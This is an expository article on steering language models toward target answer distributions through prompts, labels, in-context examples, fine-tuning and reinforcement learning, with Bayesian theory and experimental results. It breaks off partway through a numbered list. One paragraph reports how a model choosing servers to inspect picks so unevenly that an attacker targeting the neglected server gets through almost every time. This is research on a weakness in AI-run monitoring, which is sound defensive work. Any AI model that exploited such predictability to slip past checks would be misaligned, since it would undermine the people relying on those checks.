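# Prompting, label conditioning and fine-tuning as ways to steer a language model toward a target distribution of behaviour

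## What steering toward a target distribution means

If you ask a language model the same question many times, its answers form a distribution, with some share going to each possible answer. Steering toward a target distribution means changing the prompt or the model until those shares match a reference set of probabilities. The reference might be the answers of a population or a written list of percentages. Researchers want this when they use models to pilot surveys, to stand in for participants in experiments or to generate varied data.

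Without steering, a language model's answers can be far from the target distribution. A 2025 Korea Environment Institute survey of about 3,000 people included a question on which climate technology deserved priority. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) reduced the replies to two options, renewable energy (solar and wind) and circular-economy technology (recycling and waste management). People split 51 to 49. The researchers then put the two options to OpenAI's GPT-6-sol 80 times, shuffling the order and giving no hint of whose opinion they wanted. The model picked renewable energy all 80 times.

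The 100 to 0 split is the starting point, and steering has to move it to 51 to 49. It isn't a failure yet, because nobody had asked the model to imitate Koreans.

### The default distribution

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one, called the next-token distribution. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the text before it.

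The default distribution is the set of probabilities a model gives to its possible responses before anyone adds steering information. Many papers call it the prior, after the statistical term for a belief held before seeing the evidence. It depends on the model and the wording of the question, so rewording the question can change it.

A model's default also depends on how developers trained it. A base model has learned only to predict text, so its default is roughly a prediction of how a document containing the question would continue. Instruction-tuned models, such as chat assistants, are base models trained further to follow requests and give answers that people prefer.

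### Ways of moving it

Conditioning means adding text to the input to change the model's output at test time, while the weights (learned parameters) stay fixed. The simplest form is an instruction. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses requests such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." An instruction can also state the target distribution, for example by telling the model to answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

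A label is a short tag in the input that names the group, quality or outcome the response should fit, such as a line giving the respondent's region as the South. In practice, labels and instructions overlap. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) presents the same group membership as a question with its answer, as a first-person remark and as a request to answer as if one lived in that region. Some developers also put labels into the training data so that a user can set them later.

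In-context examples are worked examples placed in the prompt, and they can show either distributions or single outcomes. Meister and colleagues show the model five similar questions, each with the group's real percentages. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, mostly show single outcomes, such as one person's earlier answers or a run of numbers from an unknown source, and the model has to infer the distribution behind them. They use the term "in-context steerability" for the ability to override defaults with such information. They distinguish it from the more familiar use of examples in tasks like translation, where the examples mainly bring out a skill the model already has.

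In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects example inputs with the desired outputs and adjusts the model's weights to lower its cross-entropy loss on them. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) defines this loss as the average of −log q over the tokens in the data, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 for a token the model gave probability 0.9 and 3.91 for a token it gave probability 0.02.

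This loss can teach proportions without anyone stating them. Suppose the training set contains one question many times over, with answers A, B and C in the proportions 50/30/20, and the model starts at 90/8/2. Its average loss is

0.5 × 0.105 + 0.3 × 2.526 + 0.2 × 3.912 = 1.593.

The lowest average loss any model can reach on those answers is 1.030, and only the probabilities 50/30/20 reach it. Training that lowers the loss far enough therefore has to raise the probabilities of the neglected answers. For this to work, the examples must preserve the variation in answers. If the developer keeps only the most popular answer to each question, the same loss pushes the model toward 100/0/0. The model must also not memorise its examples, which is one reason Sorensen and colleagues make a single pass through the data.

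Two other methods are activation steering and changes to decoding. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the network's internal activations as it runs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this as a constant shift in the log odds of a concept. Decoding changes alter how the software samples from the next-token distribution. For example, a higher temperature flattens the probabilities without changing their ranking.

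### Kinds of target

Targets come from different places, and a miss means something different in each case.

One way to specify a target distribution is to state its probabilities in the prompt. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, give a model targets of this kind, including a three-way choice at 50/30/20. The prompt contains the full target, so if the model's answers come out at 90/8/2, missing information about the target is a poor explanation.

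Measured human behaviour is a harder target. Most of these distributions come from opinion surveys, and others come from choice experiments. A model may miss the target because it misjudges how the group answers, or because it judges this correctly but does not answer in those proportions. The target is also an estimate, since a survey reaches only some of the people it describes. Suh and colleagues account for this by drawing new samples from the original respondents and measuring how far each sample's distribution is from that of the full set. That distance is a realistic lower bound on any model's error.

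The last kind of target comes from the model itself. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, start from a model's default distribution p and a set S of responses that show some behaviour, for example responses containing a profane word. Their target keeps the responses in S and rescales them:

p(y | S) = p(y) / p(S) for a response y in S, and 0 for any other response.

Suppose a model swears mildly in 6 responses out of 10,000 and crudely in 4. The target distribution for swearing is then 60 per cent mild and 40 per cent crude. A method that made the model swear crudely in every response would produce the behaviour, but not in the target proportions. Steering toward the target lets researchers study rare behaviour as it would really occur, without sampling an enormous number of ordinary responses to find it. The target is set by the model's own default behaviour, so it doesn't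 depend on knowledge of an outside population.

### Reading a distribution off a model

Comparing a model with a target requires extracting a distribution from the model, and there are three common ways to do this.

The first is to read the next-token probabilities. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, looks up the probabilities of the tokens "A", "B" and "C" where the answer should begin, and rescales them to add up to one. This takes one run of the network and involves no sampling noise, but it works well only when a single token identifies the answer. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) points out that "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same word, so the first token doesn't distinguish them. The first token may also belong to a refusal ("As an AI model..."). If a model writes out its reasoning before answering, it may settle on an option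 before it reaches the answer token, and the probabilities there then reflect a choice it has already made.

The second way is to collect samples and count them. Samples are independent when every call starts from the same prompt, with no access to earlier answers. For a one-token answer at temperature 1 with no other decoding limits, each answer's share of the samples converges on its next-token probability. Counting also works for longer answers and answers that follow reasoning, where reading a single token's probability does not. The estimates are noisy, however. If a model's true probability for A is 50 per cent, the share of A has a standard error of about 9 percentage points in 30 draws and about 3.5 in 200.

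In sequential sampling, the earlier draws go back into the prompt. In batched sampling, the model writes all the draws as a list in one response, as when Meister and colleagues ask for 30 answers in a row. A model with nine As already in its context can write a B to balance the proportions, so the full set of draws can match the target even if the first draw had the wrong probabilities. These procedures therefore don't directly test the first draw's probabilities, which a simulation depends on when each call represents a separate person.

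The third way is to ask the model for the percentages, which takes only one call. The output is a verbalized distribution, such as "A: 50%, B: 30%, C: 20%". Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) observe in *Speak vs. Know* that nothing in the procedure links these written figures to the next-token probabilities that govern the model's answer when someone asks it to choose. A model can report 50% for A and still answer A nine times in ten. In a sense, each output is the best reply to its own question, because A is the most popular choice and 50/30/20 correctly describes the group.

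Meister and colleagues calculate what they call the knowledge-to-simulation gap by dividing the error of the sampled list by the error of the verbalized distribution and subtracting one. If the verbalized distribution has an error of 0.20 and the sampled list has an error of 0.30, the gap is 50 per cent. Their term for the match between model and target is distributional alignment, and a score for it is hard to interpret without knowing which read-out produced it.

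### Measuring the distance

Take the target 50/30/20 again, write it p, and take a model whose answers come out at 90/8/2, written q.

| Option | Target p | Model q | Absolute difference | p × ln(p/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.294 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.397 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.461 |
| Total (before rounding) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.563 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

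TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)| = ½ × 0.80 = 0.40.

It runs from 0 to 1, and here it means that 40 per cent of the model's answers would have to change to match the target. A uniform guess of one third for each option lies only 0.17 from this target. A model that correctly identifies the most popular answer can therefore do worse than a uniform guess, so benchmarks often report the uniform guess as a baseline.

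Total variation ignores any order among the options. Wasserstein distance accounts for order by multiplying each amount of probability that has to move by the number of steps it moves, then adding the results. If A, B and C are "very likely", "somewhat likely" and "not likely", then 0.22 has to move one step from A to B and 0.18 has to move two steps from A to C, so the distance is 0.22 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 = 0.58. Some papers report the distance in steps, while others divide it by the largest possible distance, here 2, to get 0.29. Liu and colleagues subtract that from 1 so that higher scores are better.

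KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) uses ratios:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(k) × ln(p(k)/q(k)) = 0.563.

The divergence is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. It equals the model's cross-entropy loss from the fine-tuning example minus the lowest possible loss, 1.593 − 1.030, so SFT on samples from a target is a way to reduce it. Most of the divergence comes from C, which the model gives a tenth of its target probability. If the model never answered C, the divergence would be infinite, so Xun and colleagues cap each response's contribution to prevent one missing answer from determining the whole score.

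KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Forward KL, KL(p‖q), is large when the model gives low probability to something common in the target. Reverse KL, KL(q‖p), is large when the model often produces something rare in the target, and it is 0.377 in this example. A model that answered only A would have an infinite forward KL but a reverse KL of 0.69. Total variation is at most the square root of half the forward KL (0.53 here), but KL can be large even when total variation is small.

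Accuracy on the most common answer doesn't measure how closely a model matches the full distribution of answers. If people split 50/30/20 across options A, B and C, a model gets full marks as long as A is its most likely answer, whether its own split is 90/8/2, 100/0/0 or 34/33/33. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the term "majority-default collapse" for cases where a model concentrates its probability on one option even though people are divided.

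Scoring the model person by person can be worse, because it may reward the collapse. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between respondents and draws each answer independently. A model that matched the target exactly would agree with a respondent 38 per cent of the time (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²). The 90/8/2 model would agree 48 per cent of the time, and one that always answered A would agree 50 per cent of the time. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, therefore treat agreement with individuals and fit to the distribution as separate targets that need separate validation.

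## What theory says a prompt can and cannot do

Much of the theory of prompting treats a language model as if it applied Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The model's default distribution is the prior, the prompt is the evidence, and the model's answers after the prompt follow the revised distribution, or posterior. Real models follow the rule only roughly, but it still gives definite predictions about how far a prompt can move a model. It also identifies some targets that an ideal predictor may be unable to reach with any prompt.

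### How far a label moves the default

Call the response y and the label L. The probability that both occur factors in two ways:

p(y, L) = p(L) × p(y | L) = p(y) × p(L | y)

Dividing by p(L), which is the same for every response, gives

p(y | L) ∝ p(y) × p(L | y).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the products still need rescaling to add up to one. The first factor is the default probability of the response. The second is the likelihood, or how often the label accompanies that response in the text the model learned from. Only differences in likelihood between responses affect the result, so a label that is equally common alongside every response changes nothing.

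With two options, the rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability of B divided by the probability of A. The label L multiplies the default odds by the likelihood ratio p(L | B) / p(L | A). Suppose the default probability of B is 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19, and the label is three times as likely with B as with A. The new odds are 3 to 19, so the probability of B rises only to about 14%. The same label would raise it from 50% to 75%.

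If the target for B is 60%, the odds must reach 1.5, so the label needs a likelihood ratio of 1.5 × 19 = 28.5. A label that strong would raise B to 97% in a model whose default is 50%. In the three-way example from the last section, moving from 90/8/2 to 50/30/20 requires a label that is 18 times as likely to appear with C as with A.

Bayes' rule offers one reason why a model may keep to its default even when the prompt states the target. An ideal Bayesian predictor responds to "choose B 60 per cent of the time" according to what followed such sentences in its training text. If the answers usually came in the stated proportions, the sentence is strong enough to override the default. If they seldom did, or the model learned the connection poorly, the likelihood ratio is closer to 1 and the model stays closer to its default. Bayes' rule sets no general limit on how far a label can shift a model,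 but the strength a label needs depends on the default as well as the target.

Bayes' rule holds for any joint distribution, so experiments can only test the assumption that p(y) equals the default a researcher measures by asking the question with no label. This is true only if the model treats a missing label as unknown and averages over the labels that might have been there. A chat model may instead answer an unlabelled question as the assistant, and the measured default would then be the wrong value for p(y).

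### How evidence from many examples adds up

*Learning Source Structure* (2026) traces the Bayesian account of prompts with many examples to Xie and colleagues, who in 2022 modelled training text as a mixture of hidden "concepts". On this view, each example is evidence about which concept produced the text, and the model continues accordingly. Bayesian updating multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale each source of influence adds its own term.

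*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* builds a formula from these terms. For a target concept and its alternative, the log odds of the target are

log odds = b + a·m + γN^(1−α).

Here b is the prior log odds, m is the strength of the steering vector and a is the model's sensitivity to it. N is the number of examples that fit the target concept, and γ and α describe how their evidence grows. Bigelow and colleagues first assume that every example counts equally against the alternative, which would make the evidence proportional to N. Earlier work found that a model's loss on successive examples follows a power law, so they multiply the total by a factor proportional to N^(−α). The evidence then grows linearly with N when α = 0 and as the square root of N when α = 0.5.

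They tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. In one task, the model classified the sentiment of financial sentences after seeing examples that swapped the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The formula's predictions on held-out data correlated with the model's probability of giving the swapped label at r = 0.96. Other tasks tested personas by asking the model whether it would make a given statement. For traits the model adopts readily, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation was 0.87. The sentiment task needed many more examples than the persona tasks, and other experiments directly measure this resistance to swapped labels.

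These fits are good, but they don't show that the formula extrapolates to longer prompts, because the researchers fitted all four constants to each dataset and held out steering strengths. They also fitted averages over many prompts. Steering follows the formula only at moderate strengths, and with very strong steering the answers drift toward chance.

How fast evidence grows with the number of examples makes a large difference when the default is extreme. Suppose a behaviour starts at odds of 1 to 999 and the first example doubles those odds. If evidence grows linearly, every further example doubles them again. If it grows with the square root of the number of examples, N examples multiply the starting odds by 2^√N.

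| Probability of the behaviour | Examples needed, linear evidence | Examples needed, square-root evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 7 | 49 |
| 51% | 10 | 100 |
| 89% | 13 | 169 |

Steering reduces the number of examples needed to reach even odds. If it raised the starting odds to 1 to 32, the prompt would need 5 examples when evidence grows linearly with the number of examples, and 25 when it grows with the square root of that number.

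Examples that all show the behaviour push its probability toward 100%, which makes it hard to reach a target in between. To reach 60% here, the prompt would need 10 or 11 examples in the linear case or about 111 in the square-root case, and a different default would require a different number. The other option is to use examples that show the target proportions. The model then has to infer a rate from them, like estimating a coin's bias from its flips.

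### When an optimal prompt exists

In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) use coin flips to work out when a prompt can make a trained predictor as good as possible on a target. They define a task as a probability distribution over sequences, such as the flips of a coin with a fixed bias. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly draws a task at random, generates sequences from it and adjusts the network to reduce its log loss on them. The predictor with the lowest possible average loss is a Bayesian mixture, which averages the predictions of all the tasks, weighting each by its posterior probability given the sequence so far.

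Small networks come close to this ideal. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) reports that small transformers, the type of network most language models use, behave as Bayes predictors under their training prior. *Learning Source Structure* warns that a good average loss doesn't by itself establish Bayesian behaviour.

For an ideal predictor, Genewein and colleagues show that an optimal prompt exists if two conditions hold: the target is a single task, and pretraining gave that task some probability. A long enough sequence typical of the task then concentrates the posterior on it. Suppose pretraining covered coins of every bias equally. After k heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives the next head a probability of

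(k + 1) / (n + 2).

If the target is a coin that lands heads 20% of the time, a prompt of 100 flips with 20 heads gives a predicted chance of heads of 21/102, or 20.6%. A prompt of six flips can't get so close, since one head gives 25% and no heads gives 12.5%. New flips also change the prediction more after a short prompt. If the next two flips are heads, the prediction rises from 25% to 40% after the six-flip prompt with one head, but only from 20.6% to 22% after the 100-flip prompt.

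Their experiments used a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that processes a sequence one step at a time. They pretrained both on 100-flip sequences from coins of random bias, then adapted them to the 20% coin in two ways. In prefix tuning, they kept the weights fixed and searched for the best six-position prefix to place before the flips. In weight tuning, they changed some or all of the weights. They scored each method by how much its log loss exceeded that of a predictor that knew the coin's bias.

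An exhaustive search found no ordinary six-flip prefix that reached the optimum, but a soft prompt did reach it. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well. A soft prompt is a sequence of vectors chosen by an optimiser. The vectors don't have to correspond to tokens, so they can put the network into states that no six real flips would produce. A person typing instructions into a chatbot can use only ordinary tokens, so the soft prompt's success doesn't carry over to written prompts.

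### Mixtures of tasks

The first limit concerns targets that mix several tasks. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, with biases of 20% and 80%, and then flips that same coin repeatedly. The first flip has a 50% chance of heads. Each head then makes the 80% coin four times likelier relative to the other, and each tail does the reverse. After one head the 80% coin has a posterior probability of 0.8, so the chance of another head is

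0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

A predictor pretrained on coins of every bias can't imitate this for long. The table shows its probability of heads after an unbroken run of heads, with no prompt and with two balanced prompts.

| Heads in a row so far | Ideal for the two-coin target | No prompt | Prompt of 3 heads, 3 tails | Prompt of 50 heads, 50 tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
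| 1 | 68% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 75% | 60% | 51% |
| 3 | 79% | 80% | 64% | 51% |
| 10 | 80% | 92% | 78% | 54% |

A balanced prompt gives the right probability for the first flip, but lengthening it makes the predictor more certain that the coin is fair, and neither coin in the target is fair. With no prompt, the predictor starts close to the ideal, then overshoots because its prior includes coins that almost always land heads. Both approaches fail because the prior over biases is uniform, and no sequence of flips can turn a uniform prior into a posterior with two peaks. Under many priors, further evidence narrows the posterior toward a single bias.

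In the experiments, no form of prefix tuning reached the optimum on the two-coin target. Soft prompts improved on the untuned network, but lengthening the prefix from 6 positions to 25 didn't close the remaining gap. Tuning all the weights did reach the optimum. On the transformer, so did LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weight matrices.

This limit doesn't matter for many uses of language models. If a researcher makes a separate call for each simulated person and asks one question, only the first flip counts, and a prompt that gets it to 50% is enough. The limit matters when one simulated person answers several related questions in the same context. In the two-coin population, a person's first two answers agree 68% of the time. If every simulated person behaves like a fair coin, the two answers agree 50% of the time, and nobody in the population has a consistent leaning. A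 researcher who knows the groups can avoid this problem by using ordinary software to pick the 20% or 80% type at random for each person. The prompt then has to specify only that one type, which is a single task.

It is less clear how far the mixture limit applies to a large language model. Genewein and colleagues describe exceptions, which they consider rare or artificial. In one, pretraining includes only coins with biases of one third and two thirds, and a balanced prompt leaves both equally likely. They also construct a predictor that interprets its prompt as a program and can reach any mixture that a program can specify. An English instruction such as "half of these people usually say yes and half usually say no" is rather like such a program. A chat model that had learned to carry out such instructions could escape the limit, and the coin proof doesn't rule this out.

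### Tasks missing from the training data

The second limit is that a prompt cannot steer a model toward a task that had zero probability in pretraining. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and zero times any likelihood is zero. This applies only to tasks that call for behaviour unlike anything in the training mixture. A particular bias that never came up in pretraining isn't new enough, because the network learned to handle the whole range of biases.

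It is hard to tell which side of this line a request to a language model falls on, because nobody can list the tasks implicit in the model's training text. For example, a prompt might ask the model to choose one of three answers with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The network can represent those probabilities, but its training text may have contained few passages that required it to turn stated percentages into next-token probabilities, so we need experiments to find out whether it learned to do this.

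*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes no Bayesian assumption. It studies prompts made of ordinary tokens, where a single prompt is used for a whole list of questions. It proves that for some lists, no transformer with fixed weights can produce every possible set of answers to a given accuracy if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers. It also proves that finding the best prompt is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. In its analysis, very short prompts seldom help with long tasks, and very long ones tend to produce the same answer to every question of the same length, while prompts of proportionate length can avoid both problems. These results concern the hardest cases and fixed answers to many questions, so they have little bearing on a three-way choice with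 a known target.

### What changing the weights does differently

As the last section showed, the cross-entropy loss in supervised fine-tuning is lowest only when the model's distribution q equals the distribution p in the training data, so the optimum does not depend on the model's default probability.

For a single choice with a softmax output, gradient descent moves the model's probabilities toward the training distribution, wherever they start. The slope of the loss with respect to an option's score is q − p, where q is the model's probability for that option and p is its share of the training answers. If B starts at 5% and makes up 60% of the training answers, the slope is −0.55, so gradient descent raises B's score. The updates get smaller as B becomes more likely and stop at 60%. If B starts at 10%, the first update is slightly smaller, but B still ends at 60%. By contrast, a label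 with a fixed likelihood ratio of 28.5 would raise B from 5% to 60%, or from 10% to 76%.

That result assumes representative and sufficient data, a network flexible enough to fit the data, and training that continues until the loss reaches its minimum. If the developer stops early, traces of the default behaviour remain. The argument also covers only prompts in the training distribution. Genewein and colleagues note that weight tuning permanently changes the network and can worsen its performance on its original tasks. They also cite comparisons in which learning from context generalised better than learning through weight updates.

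Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of responses that earn a high reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising expected reward alone collapses the distribution onto the highest-scoring response, or onto several if they tie. This happens even if the reward reflects people's preferences perfectly, because any probability on a slightly worse response lowers the average reward.

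The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The developer maximises

(average reward r) − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution, π is the new one and β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative for each response to zero gives log π(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β + a constant, and therefore

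π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

This has the same form as the rule for labels, with exp(r/β) in place of the likelihood, so the default remains as a factor. If B again has a 5% default and gets a reward of 1, while A gets 0, then B rises to 12.5% with β = 1 and above 99.9% with β = 0.1. Reaching 60% requires β of about 0.30, but the same β would give 76% on a model with a 10% default. A developer can cancel the default by setting the reward to β × log(p(y)/π₀(y)) for a target p, but must know both distributions beforehand.

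Keeping the default as a factor is right for some targets, such as the one in the last section that restricts the model's own distribution to responses showing some behaviour. Giving all other responses a very low reward approximates this target and leaves the proportions within the behaviour unchanged. Korbak and colleagues note that the same distribution is available without training, by drawing responses and discarding those that don't show the behaviour. If one response in a thousand shows it, each success takes about a thousand draws. A reward or a filter can also be applied to the finished text, whereas a prompt fixes only the words that come before it. Writing "Nothing in this story is violent" at the top of a page makes violence in the rest of the page less likely but doesn't rule it out.

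The formula describes training that has converged, and training in practice often fits it only loosely. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping training at the same distance from the starting model.

### How Bayesian real models are

One objection to this theory is that real language models are only roughly Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that any Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and gives a probability that the next one recovers. If it instead invents several more patients before answering, its answer may change, but the average over many such inventions should equal the original probability, because invented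 patients contain no new information. Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed such tests in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs but drifted over longer ones, and Falck and colleagues concluded that these models' learning from examples isn't Bayesian.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that such violations are a matter of degree, not a yes-or-no refutation. A model that changes its predictions when the order of the examples changes incurs extra log loss, and the size of that loss measures how far the model is from Bayesian. The predictions they examined were closer to the Bayesian answer than to the raw frequencies in the examples, by the largest margin when there were few examples.

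Coin-flip experiments measure the departures more directly. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) read next-token probabilities from several small open models. All the models favoured heads before seeing any flips. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80% whatever bias the prompt stated, but example flips moved them toward the correct rate. The researchers attribute most of the remaining error to poor priors and consider the models' updating broadly sound.

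However, the best-fitting rule discounts earlier flips, multiplying their weight by a constant before each new one. This constant ranged from 0.31 to 0.91 across models. At 0.91, the total weight of a long prompt can't exceed about 11 flips, and at 0.47, the value for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it can't exceed 2. Some discounting was appropriate in these sequences because the coin's bias changed halfway through. But if a model discounts earlier flips as quickly when the bias is constant, even a very long prompt won't hold it steadily at 20%.

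Larger models don't simply correct this. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) showed 100 coin flips to seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished more clearly between coins. Small models' predictions tended to stay too close to 50%, while those of larger models often overshot toward 0 or 100%.

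Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how firmly a model holds its estimate by how far 16 new coin flips moved it. An ideal observer would count 64 old flips as 64 whether the prompt lists them or only gives the totals. Across nine open models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, a list of 64 flips counted as 20 to 53, and a summary of the same flips as 9 to 151. The largest model was no closer to 64 than the smallest. When the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, the same flips counted as 58 to 67 in either form. A steering vector could also set the estimate, but in the two 8-billion-parameter models 16 new flips undid it.

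The same experiments are relevant to targets stated in the prompt. When Li and colleagues varied the share of heads in a list of 64 flips, Llama-3.1-8B's next-token probability of heads moved by 0.74 percentage points for each point of change. When they instead varied a rate reported by a source, it moved by 0.01 points. When asked for a numerical estimate, however, the smaller models mostly followed stated rates and summaries much more closely than lists of flips. A single likelihood ratio therefore can't describe a prompt that strongly affects one read-out and barely affects another.

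Part of the explanation may be that models also copy. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B sequences of words that traced random walks on two hidden networks, a ring and a grid. The model needed more text to adopt the grid, which takes more information to describe than the ring. This fits a prior in favour of simpler hypotheses, and copying word pairs wouldn't predict it. Other measurements showed that word pairs the model had already seen also played a role, so the researchers concluded that inference and copying work side by side.

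Genewein and colleagues accept that limited data, limited network capacity, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs can all make a model depart from the Bayesian ideal. They reply that the limits they derive hold even for an ideal predictor, and that models should approach the ideal as they improve. The first point is reasonable, since responding erratically to evidence wouldn't make a model likely to match a target that an ideal predictor misses. The second has less support so far, because neither the overshooting in *BayesBench* nor the unevenness of the weights that Li and colleagues measured diminishes in larger models. Genewein and colleagues' theorem concerns networks trained to minimise log loss on text, and developers train chat models further for other goals, so a better chat model isn't necessarily a more Bayesian one.

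## Tests in which the prompt states the exact probabilities

When the prompt states the target probabilities, the model doesn't have to infer them, so any error must arise in how it uses them to produce an answer.

In an early test of this kind, Meister and colleagues (2024) told a model the probability of heads for a biased coin and compared three read-outs. The next-token probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias, although rescaling the temperature reduced the error. Written percentages and sequences of 30 flips came much closer. The flips are better evidence of understanding, because the model had to turn the number into a series of choices, whereas it could have copied the percentages from the prompt. The same gap between the percentages a model writes and the probabilities it samples from appears in opinion data, where the model also has to estimate the target.

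### Newer models and harder distributions

In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 15 distributions, ranging from a coin with a 70% chance of 1 to heavy-tailed distributions such as the Cauchy. The prompt always named the distribution and its parameters. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single response and another 1,000 in separate calls. A model passed if a statistical test found no significant difference at the 1% level between its numbers and the target distribution.

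In single responses, the median model passed the test for one of the 15 distributions, and the best model passed for six. In separate calls, ten models passed for none, and the other model passed for one.

With 1,000 draws, a 70% coin fails the test if its share of 1s is off by more than about 4 percentage points. Most errors in separate calls were much larger. Eight of the 11 models missed the coin's stated share by 27 to 32 points, roughly the error of a model that always answers 1. In single responses, no model missed it by more than 16 points.

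Zhao and colleagues also asked six models for 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat, for use with an image generator. The prompt stated how gender, ethnicity, height and coat colour should be distributed. GPT-4o described men in 75% of cases, against a target of 49.5%, and Llama 4 Scout described women in 97%. GPT-4o never described a Hispanic person, although the target was 20%. Llama 3.3 was supposed to use seven colours equally often but made 96% of the coats green. The target standard deviation for height was 10 cm, but no model exceeded 6 cm.

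Gu and colleagues calculated how much such errors could help an attacker in a security task. A model was prompted to choose one of four servers to inspect, each with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit a pattern. Inspecting the servers equally often would let 75% of attacks through. Over 1,024 separate calls, three Gemini models inspected one server so rarely that an attacker who targeted it would have succeeded 96.6 to 99.9% of the time. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, was at the upper end of that range.

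### Skewed defaults and uncoordinated calls

These failures have two causes. The model's default probabilities are skewed, and separate calls can't coordinate to correct the skew.

Gu and colleagues measured the skew directly by asking Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, for a random digit from 0 to 9. The model put 66% of its next-token probability on one digit and 31% on another. The corresponding base model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. But the base models in Gupta and colleagues' coin experiments largely ignored the stated bias. An equal split is a poor test of whether a model follows stated probabilities, because a model that spreads its probability evenly by default can pass it while ignoring the prompt.

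Some of the skew depends on the order of the options. When Gu and colleagues listed five moves as left, right, up, down and fire, the model favoured "up". When they put "up" and "down" first, it favoured "left" and "right". No temperature setting up to 2 made the samples pass a test of fit, and at higher settings the models increasingly failed to give a readable answer.

The lack of coordination matters because no single answer to a 50/30/20 choice is wrong. Only the full set of answers can miss the target, and each call is made without access to the others. The set would differ from the target only by sampling noise if every call gave A a probability of 50%, but if every call gives A 90%, later calls won't correct the excess.

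Showing the model its earlier draws helps it somewhat to coordinate new ones. When the prompt listed all previous draws, Gemini 2.5 Pro came reasonably close to an equal split of the ten digits, partly by avoiding digits it had just used, which a true random source wouldn't do. When the prompt showed only the last draw, the model jumped back and forth between low digits and 7. When it produced many draws in a single response, it sometimes repeated the same pattern every ten numbers, and across repeated runs the first number in the list was still skewed away from the target. Neither showing earlier draws nor producing many in one response worked well for a normal distribution (the bell curve).

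Another experiment kept the calls separate but gave each one a different random number between 0 and 1, which the model only had to convert into an answer. For a 50/30/20 target, for example, it could answer A below 0.5, B from 0.5 to 0.8 and C above that. Qwen3 models with 4 billion or more parameters passed the test of fit for equally likely digits, and those with 8 billion or more also passed for a normal distribution. This is good evidence that these models understand the target and fail in ordinary calls because they generate randomness poorly.

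### Verbalized rejection sampling

Two prompting methods build on this. The first adapts rejection sampling, a standard technique that draws candidates from an easy distribution and discards some of them so that the rest follow the target. Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping Against All Odds*, describe the procedure to the model in words. For a coin that should give 1 with probability p, it works as follows:

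1. Ordinary software flips a fair coin to get a candidate, 0 or 1.
2. The prompt describes the target, the fair coin and the candidate, and asks whether to accept it.
3. The model writes out its reasoning and answers T (accept) or F (reject).
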